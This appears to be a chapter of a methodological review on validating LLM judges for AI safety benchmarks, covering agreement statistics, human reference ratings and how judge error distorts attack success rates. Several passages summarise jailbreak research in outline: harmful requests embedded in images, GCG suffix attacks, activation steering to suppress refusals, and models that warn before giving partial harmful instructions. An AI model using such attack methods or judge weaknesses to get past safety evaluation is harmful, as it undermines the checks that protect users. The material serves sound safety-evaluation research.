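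Agreement can vary between criteria even under one policy. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) assessed how models respond to users who show signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three LLM judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 for "Embellishes" to 0.97 for "No Referral". Some of this range may come from how often each problem occurred. Still, a developer who wants to know whether a model embellishes delusions should not rely on the overall kappa.

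### Languages and related models

The largest official tests of judges across languages come from an international network of government AI safety institutes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. A third model judged the answers, and annotators from the institutes reviewed its judgments.

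The institutes found the judge promising as a baseline but wanted human oversight, especially for subtle harms and mixed signals. Some responses in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Telugu and Kiswahili began with a warning and then gave partial instructions for causing harm. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models tended to avoid direct refusals. A judge that understands a language well may therefore still do worse in it because of how models respond in that language.

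The institutes' main measure was the discrepancy rate, the share of responses on which judge and human disagree. This rate does not distinguish missed harms from false alarms. Each institute annotated between one and three languages, and most languages had few reviewers. A higher discrepancy rate in one language could therefore result from stricter annotators or from worse performance by the judge.

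*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later exercise that tested AI agents in nine languages on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models judged the agents' actions, and the developer of one listed support only for English. The exercise could therefore compare judges with different language support, but the annotators could see the judges' verdicts before giving their own. This probably made them agree with the judges more often than independent annotators would have.

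That exercise was in July 2025, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later joint test published by the network. For Indian languages, *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas between judge and human safe/unsafe labels of 0.84 in Hindi, 0.84 in Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. These are encouraging because they are high and similar, although a judge can have similar kappas in two languages while being too strict in one and too lenient in the other.

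*IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels on 3,000 responses, balanced across languages, models and types of harm. The average kappa was 0.63 across languages and 0.64 across types of harm. Neither average would show whether one language had a much lower kappa. Weighted kappa, which penalises near misses less, was slightly higher at 0.67, so the paper attributes many of the disagreements to borderline cases. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses parallel items, which have the same content in several languages, so a researcher can attribute a changed verdict to the language or the translation rather than to different answers.

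A benchmark can also compare languages without validating its judge separately in each. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports that Claude 4.5 Opus gave safe answers to 44.6% of requests in Hausa, a West African language, and 37.1% in English. It attributes the difference to the model, but it reports its judge's errors only for both languages combined. Suppose that, in each language, 62% of Claude's answers were unsafe and the judge wrongly flagged 13% of the safe ones. If the judge caught 93% of unsafe answers in English and 81% in Hausa, that would produce the whole difference, and the average would still match its overall sensitivity of 87%.

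The same study tested whether its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured a related model. On a subset of 150 responses, it rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% of them safe. Both judges rated 40% of Claude's answers safe. The paper calls the difference on Gemini's answers "kinship bias". If the subset had 50 answers from each model, the difference is four answers, which is too few to rule out chance, and the comparison does not show which judge was right. Krumdick and colleagues have better evidence because they used expert labels. On average, their judges were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it.

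### An image study whose main comparisons survived

Uneven agreement does not always change a benchmark's conclusions. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues studied attacks that put a harmful request into an image in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026). The baseline image contained only the request as text. In the other three conditions, the researchers shrank the text and surrounded it with padding, random photographs or generated scenes related to the request. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses using the StrongREJECT criteria, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a successful attack.

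One person labelled 250 responses from the four conditions. The researchers deliberately included many with scores near 0.5, where a small error changes the verdict. The table also gives the judge's attack success rates for Gemma-3-4B, the model these changes affected most. The last column adds the shift to those rates, assuming the same shift holds for Gemma.

| Condition | Responses checked | Kappa | Shift with human labels (points) | Success rate on Gemma, judge | Success rate on Gemma, shifted |
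|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 69 | 0.68 | +7.2 | 29% | 37% |
| Padding | 64 | 0.59 | +1.6 | 46% | 48% |
| Random photographs | 59 | 0.58 | −3.4 | 64% | 61% |
| Related scenes | 58 | 0.50 | +3.4 | 60% | 63% |

All three modified images remain more effective than the baseline. The two most effective conditions swap ranks, but Chen and colleagues had already treated them as statistically indistinguishable. They conclude that using human labels does not reverse any of the main rankings, and the corrected rates support this. Each kappa has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, so the range from 0.50 to 0.68 could be due to chance.

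The sizes of the effects are less certain than their order. The judge may exaggerate the difference between random photographs and the baseline by 11 points (95% interval −4 to +25). The measured difference is 35 points, so 10 points would remain even with the largest error in this interval. For padding, the measured difference is 17 points and the possible exaggeration runs from −9 to +20, so the judge's error could account for all of it.

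Chen and colleagues say they weighted the shifts to represent the full conditions, but the reported shifts match the unweighted differences in the checked sample, apart from rounding. That sample has extra borderline responses, so the shifts in the full data are probably smaller, which would strengthen the paper's conclusion about the ordering.

The human annotator also did not label responses from the comparison behind the paper's most specific finding, that attacks on another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, succeeded about 12 points less often when the pictures no longer related to the request. The paper acknowledges that its conclusions depend on the judge. In the four conditions with human labels, the success rates from two automated judges differed by about 2, 8, 18 and 10 points, so the choice of judge affected some conditions much more than others.

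### Testing for differences between groups

A researcher should specify the groups before looking at the results, starting with those the benchmark compares. If the benchmark ranks models, the researcher needs the judge's error rates for each model, and if it compares languages, for each language. The researcher should also consider grouping by style, topic and difficulty, because there is evidence that these affect judges.

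The researcher reports sensitivity and specificity for each group, with intervals. In the invented example, the judge misses 52% of unsafe responses in the second language (95% interval 33% to 70%) and 4% in English (2% to 7%). Kappa is less suitable for this comparison because it also depends on how common unsafe responses are in each group. Estimating a sensitivity near 80% to within ten points takes about 60 unsafe responses. If only one response in ten is unsafe, the researcher would need to label a random sample of about 600 responses from each group.

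A test of interaction checks whether the judge's errors differ between groups by more than chance would explain. For safe/unsafe labels, a researcher can use the logistic regression

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{judge flags}) = \beta_0+\beta_1 H+\beta_2 G+\beta_3 HG$$

where $H$ is 1 if the human label is unsafe and $G$ is 1 if the response belongs to the second group. The term $\beta_2$ compares false alarm rates between the groups, and $\beta_2+\beta_3$ compares sensitivities. In the invented example, $\beta_2$ is zero because the false alarm rate is 4% in both languages. The estimate of $\beta_3$ is −3.3, with a 95% interval from −5.6 to −0.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with only 25 unsafe responses in the second language. For graded scores, the interaction between grader and model proposed by Dubois and colleagues serves the same purpose.

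Some groups will be too small for a useful estimate of their own. Partial pooling combines the group's result with the overall average:

$$\hat s_g = w_g\,s_g+(1-w_g)\,\bar s, \qquad w_g=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+v_g}$$

Here $s_g$ is the group's observed sensitivity, $\bar s$ the average over all groups, $\tau$ the standard deviation of true sensitivities between groups, and $v_g$ the sampling variance of $s_g$. Suppose the average is 90% and $\tau$ is five percentage points. If the judge catches 7 of 10 unsafe responses in one group, the pooled estimate for that group is 86%. If it catches 70 of 100, the estimate is 75%, because the larger sample gets more weight.

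Partial pooling prevents overreaction to a few unlucky cases, but it can also make a small group on which the judge does fail look nearly normal, so researchers should also publish the raw counts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a judge's error rates when estimating a model's results and offers a stratified version for judges that perform unevenly.

### Chance findings

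A researcher who checks many groups will usually find one where the judge looks worse, even if it performs equally well in all of them. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% in each of 20 groups, and the researcher checks 20 unsafe responses from each. In about six out of ten such validations, at least one group will show a sensitivity of 75% or less. Significance tests have the same problem. If there are no real differences, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of finding at least one by chance. The accuracy figures for each combination of model and attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* need the same caution.

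A researcher can correct for the number of tests. Holm's method, for example, starts by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. Chen and colleagues applied it to 13 comparisons of attack success rates, and five remained significant. For a group that nobody named in advance, a better check is to label new responses from that group and see whether the judge fails again.

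As with the paired t-test, a non-significant result does not show that the judge treats the groups equally. The researcher can instead set the largest acceptable difference beforehand, as the FDA proposed for oximeters, and require the whole confidence interval to lie within that limit. If the limit were ten percentage points and the interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from −4 to +18, the researcher would need more labels before using the judge to compare those groups.

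## How far human ratings can serve as the reference

The statistics described so far count any difference from the human rating as the judge's error. But human raters make mistakes too, and they sometimes disagree because they hold different views of what counts as harmful. Noisy ratings can make a good judge look bad, and an ordinary judge can look better than people if the comparison is unfair.

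### Repeatability and attenuation

Repeatability is how closely a rater or judge reproduces its own score on the same response. To measure it, a researcher asks each rater to score some responses twice, far enough apart that the rater has forgotten the first score. If $d$ is the difference between the two scores, the rater's random error has a standard deviation (SD) of

$$s_w = \sqrt{\overline{d^2}/2}$$

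where the bar denotes the average over responses. On 95% of responses, the two scores should differ by less than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,s_w$. A rater with an $s_w$ of 5 on a scale from 0 to 100 can therefore differ from their own earlier score by almost 14 points.

Researchers can mistake poor repeatability for disagreement between methods. *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard* (Omoumi and Obuchowski, 2021) discusses a study that compared two ways of scanning the spine. Agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was as low as 0.39 for some features, but the study did not report how well each radiologist agreed with their own earlier readings. Without that information, we can't tell whether the scans differed or the radiologists were inconsistent.

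Charles Spearman worked out the effect of such noise on correlation in 1904. Let $R_h$ and $R_j$ be the reliability of the human and judge scores, meaning the share of their variance that is not random error. If the errors are independent, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_h R_j}$$

This weakening is called attenuation. When raters have equally large, independent errors, $R_h$ equals the correlation between any two raters' scores. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.5, a judge that tracked their shared opinion perfectly would correlate with either person's ratings at only $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$.

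The invented judge from earlier sections correlates at 0.92 with the true severity of a response. If a single human rating has an error with an SD of 10, the judge's correlation with that rating falls to 0.82. The same error widens the judge's limits of agreement from −19 and +15 to −28 and +24.

Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by $\sqrt{R_h R_j}$, where $R_h$ and $R_j$ are the reliabilities of the human ratings and the judge, but the result depends on which kind of reliability they use. A rater's agreement with their own earlier scores partly reflects that person's stable opinions, while agreement between raters reflects only what they share. The correction also fails if the judge and the raters make the same mistakes, for example because a confident tone misleads both. These shared errors raise the observed correlation, and the correction raises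 it further.

### Repeatable judges can be wrong

Because a judge can repeat the same error on every run, high repeatability doesn't rule out a strong bias.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as judges on three public benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. In one benchmark, MT-Bench, a judge chooses the better of two answers. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so a judge without position bias should choose each position half the time. They define position bias as how far a judge's actual rate is from one half.

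Norman and colleagues measured repeatability and position bias for 16 of the judges. Two had a repeatability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10: Qwen 3 8B (0.992 and 0.192) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.988 and 0.125). A judge that always prefers the same position will naturally repeat its verdicts, though Norman and colleagues call this combination a paradox. They also ran every model at temperature 0, the setting that makes output least random.

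The other 14 judges did not show this combination, so the study does not support the suggestion that the most repeatable judges are among the least valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a repeatability of 0.977, a position bias of only 0.038 and the highest kappa with the human labels on MT-Bench. Most safety judges score one response at a time, so they can't have a position bias, but their other biases may be just as repeatable.

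Norman and colleagues also report that percent agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge, and attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance can't explain a gap that large. With three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but the judges with about 85% agreement had kappas near 0.5. Much of the gap probably arises because the percentages leave out comparisons that humans called ties, while kappa apparently includes them.

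### Comparing a judge with the human average

Validation papers often claim that the judge matches the human average better than humans match each other. This is weak evidence because the judge is compared with an average, which removes much of the raters' noise, while each human is compared with another noisy individual.

Suppose that every pair of raters correlates at $r$ and that all have the same variance. The correlation between one rater and the average of $m$ others is

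$$r_{\text{held-out}} = r\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\,r}}$$

If 16 raters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, any one of them correlates at about 0.68 with the average of the other 15. A judge that also correlates at 0.68 with the average is only as good as a typical rater, but it would look much better than one if compared with the pairwise figure of 0.5. The fair comparison is with a held-out human, a rater whose scores the researcher leaves out of the average.

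If the benchmark would otherwise use the average of three raters, the judge has to do as well as that average, which in this example correlates at 0.83 with the average of the other 13 raters.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* makes the unfair comparison. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the average of 16 managers' ratings, while pairs of managers correlated at 0.158 on average. The paper concludes that the judge matches the experts' overall opinion more consistently than any single expert matches another. This is false for at least one pair of managers, whose ratings correlated at 0.88.

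The paper doesn't report a held-out comparison, but the formula gives an estimate of about 0.34 for one manager against the other 15. The judge's lead shrinks from 0.56 to about 0.37 but doesn't disappear, so the judge may track the managers' shared opinion better than one manager does. All these figures are uncertain because they come from only ten scenarios. The managers' scores also averaged 4.58 out of 5, which left little variation to correlate. The judge averaged 3.53, a downward bias of about one point.

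Hasan, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment*, made the fair comparison. Their judge, GPT-5.4, scored transcripts of clinicians talking to simulated patients. They compared it with the average of five human rating sources, and then compared each human source with the average of the other four:

| Rater | Correlation with the others' average | Mean absolute error |
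|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.759 | 0.106 |
| Actors who played the patients | 0.680 | 0.155 |
| Observer 1 | 0.806 | 0.111 |
| Observer 2 | 0.625 | 0.145 |
| Observer 3 | 0.825 | 0.128 |
| Observer 4 | 0.642 | 0.126 |

The judge ranks third on correlation, within the human range. Its average included one more human source, which would raise a typical correlation by only about 0.01. A larger concern is that Hasan and colleagues chose this judge from ten configurations using the same ratings, so its figures are probably slightly too good.

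The table also covers only the overall score. For one of the three skills, being explicit, the judge's correlation with the human average was 0.43. Without held-out human figures for that skill, readers can't tell whether the judge was poor at rating it or people also found it hard to rate.

### Responses on which people disagree

An overall figure can hide how a judge performs on clear cases. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, therefore grouped items by how far people agreed about them. One of their datasets, MNLI, contains about 10,000 pairs of sentences. Five people had labelled whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled each pair 20 times, and the researchers compared its most frequent label with the human majority, using Krippendorff's alpha:

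| People who chose the majority label | Share of items | Human–human alpha | Judge–majority alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The judge seems slightly better than a person overall, but only because of items on which people disagreed. It still made errors on items where all five people chose the same label.

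Even random labels can appear to outperform people on contested items. If two people disagree about whether a response is safe, a random label of "safe" or "unsafe" will always match one of them, even though they don't match each other. Elangovan and colleagues confirmed this effect in a simulation.

Their grouping also makes the judge look worse on clear items. The human alpha there is 1.00 because the group includes only items on which all five people agreed, so it doesn't show that a sixth person would always agree with them.

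He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, added held-out humans and tests for this selection effect. They reanalysed three benchmarks in which language models rate programmers' work. Six people had rated how well 400 commit messages, the notes that accompany changes to a program, explained the reason for the change. In another benchmark, each of 1,163 summaries of code had ratings from three of nine people. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for GPT-4 on the messages and GPT-4-turbo on the Java summaries:

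| | Judge and human median | Humans with each other | Held-out human and median of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, all | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages, most contested half | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Content of summaries, all | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Content of summaries, most contested 4% | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

On the contested messages, the judge's lead fell from 0.24 to 0.06 when the judge was compared with a held-out human, and the remaining difference was not significant. The lead fell to 0.03 when He and colleagues used three raters to pick the contested messages and the other three to assess the judge.

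The judge still led the human raters on contested summaries after one human was held out. He and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's rating of each summary with one of its three human ratings, and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. The held-out human ratings also came out ahead, by 0.48 on the Java summaries and 0.39 on the Python ones. Selecting items on which two people disagree guarantees poor agreement between those two but does not affect the third rater, so the judge's lead is not evidence that it understands contested items better than people do.

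Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had alphas of 0.59, 0.49 and 0.52 on the content of Java summaries, compared with 0.84 for held-out humans. Better instructions or a simple correction might narrow the gap, because He and colleagues reused prompts written for older models, and alpha also falls when a judge is consistently too strict.

They also propose a score that gives clear items more weight:

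$$\mathrm{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(D_i^{\text{random}}-D_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,(D_i^{\text{random}}-C_i)}, \qquad w_i = \max(0,\ D_i^{\text{random}}-C_i)$$

For item $i$, $D_i$ is the average distance between judge and human scores, $C_i$ the average distance between two humans' scores, and $D_i^{\text{random}}$ the distance expected from random scores. A judge that scores at random gets about 0, and one that agrees with people as closely as they agree with each other gets 1. If three people score an item 1, 3 and 5, its weight is usually zero. The score is therefore useful for ranking judges on clear cases but can't show how a judge handles controversial ones.

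### More than one defensible rating

A single rater may find several ratings reasonable for the same answer. For example, an answer about mixing household chemicals could count as a safety warning or as instructions, depending on how the rater reads the criteria. Most validations still make the rater choose one label.

Forcing raters to choose one label loses information. Suppose that 30% of raters label an answer unsafe and 70% label it safe. Each rater may be sure of their label, or all of them may find both labels defensible and most choose "safe" when forced. A company that wanted to block anything that most raters think could reasonably be called unsafe would block the answer only in the second case, but the labels are identical in both.

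In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects the choice of judge. They asked eight language models to rate items from 11 tasks in two ways, by choosing one label and by choosing every label that could reasonably apply. The models differed widely in how they resolved unclear cases when they had to choose one label.

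The human data contained only single choices, so the researchers varied the assumed probability that a person who chose the negative label, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. For each probability, they compared the judge that ranked best on a standard agreement measure with the judge whose decisions most closely matched people's.

On a toxicity task, the usual method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh of eight. Under the modelled human ratings, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. The 30% figure depends on an assumed probability that nobody measured for these raters. The study shows that forced choices can lead a researcher to pick the wrong judge, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

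Guerdan and colleagues recommend giving raters a clearly defined "maybe" option, or instructions on which label to choose when both apply. A researcher who already has forced-choice ratings can collect both types of rating for about 100 items, which recovered most of the benefit in the paper's experiments.

### Tests of whether a judge can replace a rater

Radiologists face a similar problem when they have no definitive test to check a new kind of scan against. Omoumi and Obuchowski recommend testing for interchangeability by comparing how much readers differ when they all use the current scan with how much they differ when one of them uses the new scan. Barnhart and Haber likewise consider two methods interchangeable if they differ no more than repeated measurements by one method.

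Obuchowski, Subhas and Schoenhagen (2014), in *Testing for interchangeability of imaging tests*, give a formula for graded results. Applied to a judge, it is

$$\gamma = E(j-h)^2 - E(h-h')^2$$

where $j$ is the judge's score, $h$ and $h'$ are scores from two different people, and $E$ denotes the average over responses. The researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Fix an acceptance limit for $\gamma$ before looking at the data.
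2. Have at least two people and the judge score every response independently.
3. Calculate both average squared differences and subtract one from the other.
4. Accept the judge only if the upper confidence limit for $\gamma$ is below the acceptance limit.

The result depends heavily on the raters. The table applies the formula to the invented judge, with human raters who have no bias:

| | Two humans | Judge and human | $\gamma$ |
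|---|---|---|---|
| Rater error SD 10, all responses | 200 | 176 | −24 |
| Rater error SD 10, severity 80 | 200 | 332 | +132 |
| Rater error SD 5, all responses | 50 | 101 | +51 |

When human raters are noisy, the judge disagrees with them less than they disagree with each other, even though it scores harmful responses far too low. With more careful raters, it does worse than a person, so a researcher could make a judge pass by recruiting careless raters. Omoumi and Obuchowski add that a new method must be interchangeable with the old one for every kind of information the old one provides. For a safety judge, this means testing severe responses separately.

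Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that also works for labels. It needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 randomly chosen items:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, measure how well the judge's label matches the remaining annotators' labels, and do the same for the annotator set aside.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge matches at least as well as that annotator, $\rho^f$, and the share on which the annotator matches at least as well as the judge, $\rho^h$. Ties count towards both.
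4. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where the margin $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
5. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests.
6. Accept the judge if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose the judge matches better on 14 of 100 items, the annotator on 16, and they tie on 70. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.84 and $\rho^h$ is 0.86. With a margin of 0.15, the judge beats this annotator at the 5% level before the correction for multiple tests. Winning therefore means the judge is not much worse than the annotator. With three annotators, a judge also passes if it beats two, even if it is far worse than the third.

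On nine of the ten datasets tested, at least one of six language models passed with at least one prompting method. But the standard version of the test is risky for safety labels, because most responses may be safe. Suppose that 5% of responses are unsafe and that three annotators each mislabel 5% of responses at random. Compared with the annotator set aside, a judge that labelled everything safe would match the other two better exactly as often as it matched them worse. With 100 items and a margin of 0.1, it would usually pass. A safety benchmark would need the variant that Calderon and colleagues offer for unbalanced labels.

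*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a related test for datasets in which different people label different items. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with at least three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if the test shows that alpha has not fallen by more than a set margin. With three labels per item, the usual margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, so if alpha is 0.60 with only human labels, it must stay above 0.56 with the judge's labels included.

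This test would reject the judge that labels everything safe, because it would reduce alpha from about 0.45 to 0.20 in the example with 5% unsafe responses. Across 20 datasets, Omar and colleagues found that judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 95 when each judge used its best prompting method. They recommend the test only if the human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that the raters have little agreement to preserve.

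### Whose ratings count

All these tests compare the judge with the people who happened to be on the panel. Suppose that 80% of raters belong to one group and 20% to another. The groups disagree on one response in ten, everyone agrees on the rest, and the judge always matches the larger group. The judge then agrees with a randomly chosen rater on 98% of responses, while two random raters agree on 97%. The judge therefore scores slightly better than a human rater, even though it disagrees with the smaller group on every disputed response.

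Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a judge can pass their test without matching the ratings of a smaller group, and propose running the test separately within each group. Few safety datasets have enough raters for this. A panel of three people drawn at random from this population would include nobody from the smaller group about half the time.

DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations that Google researchers published in 2023, was designed for comparing safety ratings across groups of people. In one part, more than 100 people of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds rated each of 350 conversations. Researchers can therefore check whether an automated judge agrees more with some groups than with others, and whether a majority label hides a consistent difference between groups.

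The choice between experts and lay raters can matter even more. Narayanan's judge matched experts far better than crowdworkers on the same summaries. Which panel is the better reference depends on the question. A chemist can tell whether instructions for making a toxin would work, and a lay rater usually can't. But a chemist has no special authority on whether a joke demeans a religious group, and members of that group may notice things that other raters miss. Experts can also disagree with each other, as the clinicians in OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations did.

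### Noise to average out or information to keep

Many researchers treat disagreement among raters as noise. A benchmark usually needs one label per response, and averaging several ratings reduces the effect of careless mistakes. Omar and colleagues take this view for most uses of human labels, because the opinion that raters share is what matters in those cases.

Others regard disagreement as part of the result. Elangovan and colleagues argue that researchers should not dismiss it as poor labelling, because readers of the same text can legitimately perceive it differently. They propose comparing whole distributions of ratings. The researcher groups responses by their median human score, $r$, and calculates

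$$JS_b = \sum_r \frac{n_r}{n}\,JS(P_r^{h},\,P_r^{j})$$

where $n_r$ is the number of responses in a group, and $P_r^{h}$ and $P_r^{j}$ are the distributions of human and judge scores in it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, $JS$, is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Plotting the distributions can be more useful than the number. When Mistral Large rated summaries for coherence from 1 to 5, it almost never gave a 5, although the median human score was 5 for over 24% of the summaries.

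Guerdan and colleagues object that this measure still relies on forced choices. It can also miss errors on individual responses, because a judge could produce the right mix of scores for a group but assign them to the wrong responses.

Repeat ratings help decide which view fits a particular dataset. Suppose the average squared difference between two people's scores is 200. If each person's scores vary with an SD of 5 when rating the same item again, random error accounts for $2 \times 5^2 = 50$ of that. The other 150 comes from stable differences between the raters, and asking the same people again would not remove it. Some of those differences may be misunderstandings of the criteria, which better instructions could fix. The rest are differences of opinion, and averaging them produces a score that perhaps no rater would defend.

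How a benchmark should treat disagreement among raters depends on what its score is meant to represent. If its criteria define harm as instructions that would work, most disagreement is probably error. If they define harm as content that people find unacceptable, the share of raters who object is more informative than a single label, which doesn't show who finds the content unacceptable.

### When the judge is more accurate than the raters

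An automated judge may be more accurate than its human raters, for example on chemistry questions or long answers. Agreement with those raters then underestimates the judge's accuracy. If people label 90% of responses correctly, a judge that is always right agrees with them on only 90%, while one that reproduced all their labels, mistakes included, would agree on 100%.

The effect is larger when unsafe responses are rare. Suppose that 5% of responses are unsafe and that people mislabel 5% of the safe responses and 5% of the unsafe ones. Half of the responses they call unsafe are actually safe. A perfect judge would have a measured sensitivity of 50%, so a researcher would probably reject it.

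A judge may have low agreement with human raters because it is more accurate than they are or because it is less accurate. To find out which, researchers need evidence more accurate than the original ratings. For factual questions, they can use reference answers written by specialists or responses whose harmfulness a laboratory test has settled. They can also ask a panel with more expertise to review disputed responses, without telling them which label came from the judge.

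That panel should also review a random sample of responses on which the judge and the raters agree. If it sees only the disagreements, it will miss the cases where both were wrong, and the judge's accuracy will look too high. This matters most when the judge and the raters are likely to make the same mistakes, such as rating a response as safe because it opens with a polite refusal, even though it then gives the harmful instructions.

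A review of this kind can't settle disagreements about values. A judge might be measurably better than any single rater at predicting what most people would find acceptable, but the benchmark's designers would still have to decide whether the majority's view should determine the label.

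## What judge error does to reported rates and rankings

A benchmark that counts a judge's verdicts reports the share of responses the judge flags, which can differ greatly from the share people would call unsafe. A researcher who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can calculate this difference and estimate the true rate from the reported one.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

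A judge flags two groups of responses: the unsafe ones it catches and the safe ones it mistakes for unsafe. With sensitivity $Se$, specificity $Sp$ and a true rate of $\pi$, the reported rate is

$$\hat\pi = Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi) = (1-Sp) + J\pi, \qquad J = Se+Sp-1$$

The quantity $J$ is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe responses equally often. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, $J$ is 0.8:

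| True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% |

Even a model that never gave an unsafe answer would have a reported rate of 10%. The judge's errors also shrink every difference between models, multiplying it by $J$. If one model gives unsafe answers 5% of the time and another 10%, their reported rates are 14% and 18%. The gap falls from five points to four, and the second model's rate appears only 29% higher than the first's when it is actually twice as high.

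The reported rate is too high when the true rate is below $(1-Sp)/(2-Se-Sp)$, and too low when it is above. Even a lenient judge can therefore overstate harm when harm is rare. The judge in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* missed 13 of 112 unsafe responses in its validation sample and flagged 1 of 88 safe ones. With those error rates, it would overstate any true rate below about 9%.

### How a ranking reverses

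If the judge has the same error rates on every model and $J$ is positive, the gaps shrink but the order stays the same. Different error rates can reverse the order:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Unsafe responses caught, share of all | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| False alarms, share of all | 4.5% | 11.4% |
| Reported rate | 13.5% | 15.9% |

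Model B is safer, but the judge rates it as less safe, perhaps because it mentions dangerous things when it explains its refusals at length. The ranking reverses when the judge's specificity on model B falls below about 90.5%.

Testing more responses doesn't correct the ranking. With 5,000 from each model, the wrong order would be statistically significant (p < 0.001). In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should treat attack success rates as estimates, as medical researchers treat survival rates in a trial. Confidence intervals and significance tests account for sampling variation but not systematic measurement error. The two rates also have to measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues find that in comparisons of attack success rates they often don't, which is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment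 with three-year survival under another.

### Two judges, two different rankings

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight evaluators to identical responses. They attacked Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with GCG, a method that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. One of the researchers then labelled all 1,040 responses. The published rates and totals give the errors of two of the evaluators on each model:

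| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Human labels:** attack success rate | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| **HarmBench classifier:** attack success rate | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| Missed harms | 5 of 22 | 16 of 26 |
| False alarms | 6 of 498 | 0 of 494 |
| **OpenAI Moderation:** attack success rate | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Missed harms | 15 of 22 | 20 of 26 |
| False alarms | 11 of 498 | 34 of 494 |

Llama-3 could rank as the more robust model under the HarmBench classifier but the less robust under OpenAI Moderation. Most of the successful attacks on Llama-3 that the HarmBench classifier missed were requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation scores only the response, without the request, and nearly all its false alarms on Llama-3 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

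The human labels show no significant difference between the models, so neither evaluator reversed an established order. Each produced a difference that the labels do not support, although only OpenAI Moderation's remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The other six evaluators put the two models within a point of each other. All eight evaluators found GCG far less effective than an attack that alters the model's internal activations to suppress refusals, so the choice of evaluator did not change that ranking, but it did change the size of the gap, which ranged from 58 to 91 points. Raising the cutoff from 3 to 5 on one judge's five-point scale also lowered GCG's success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

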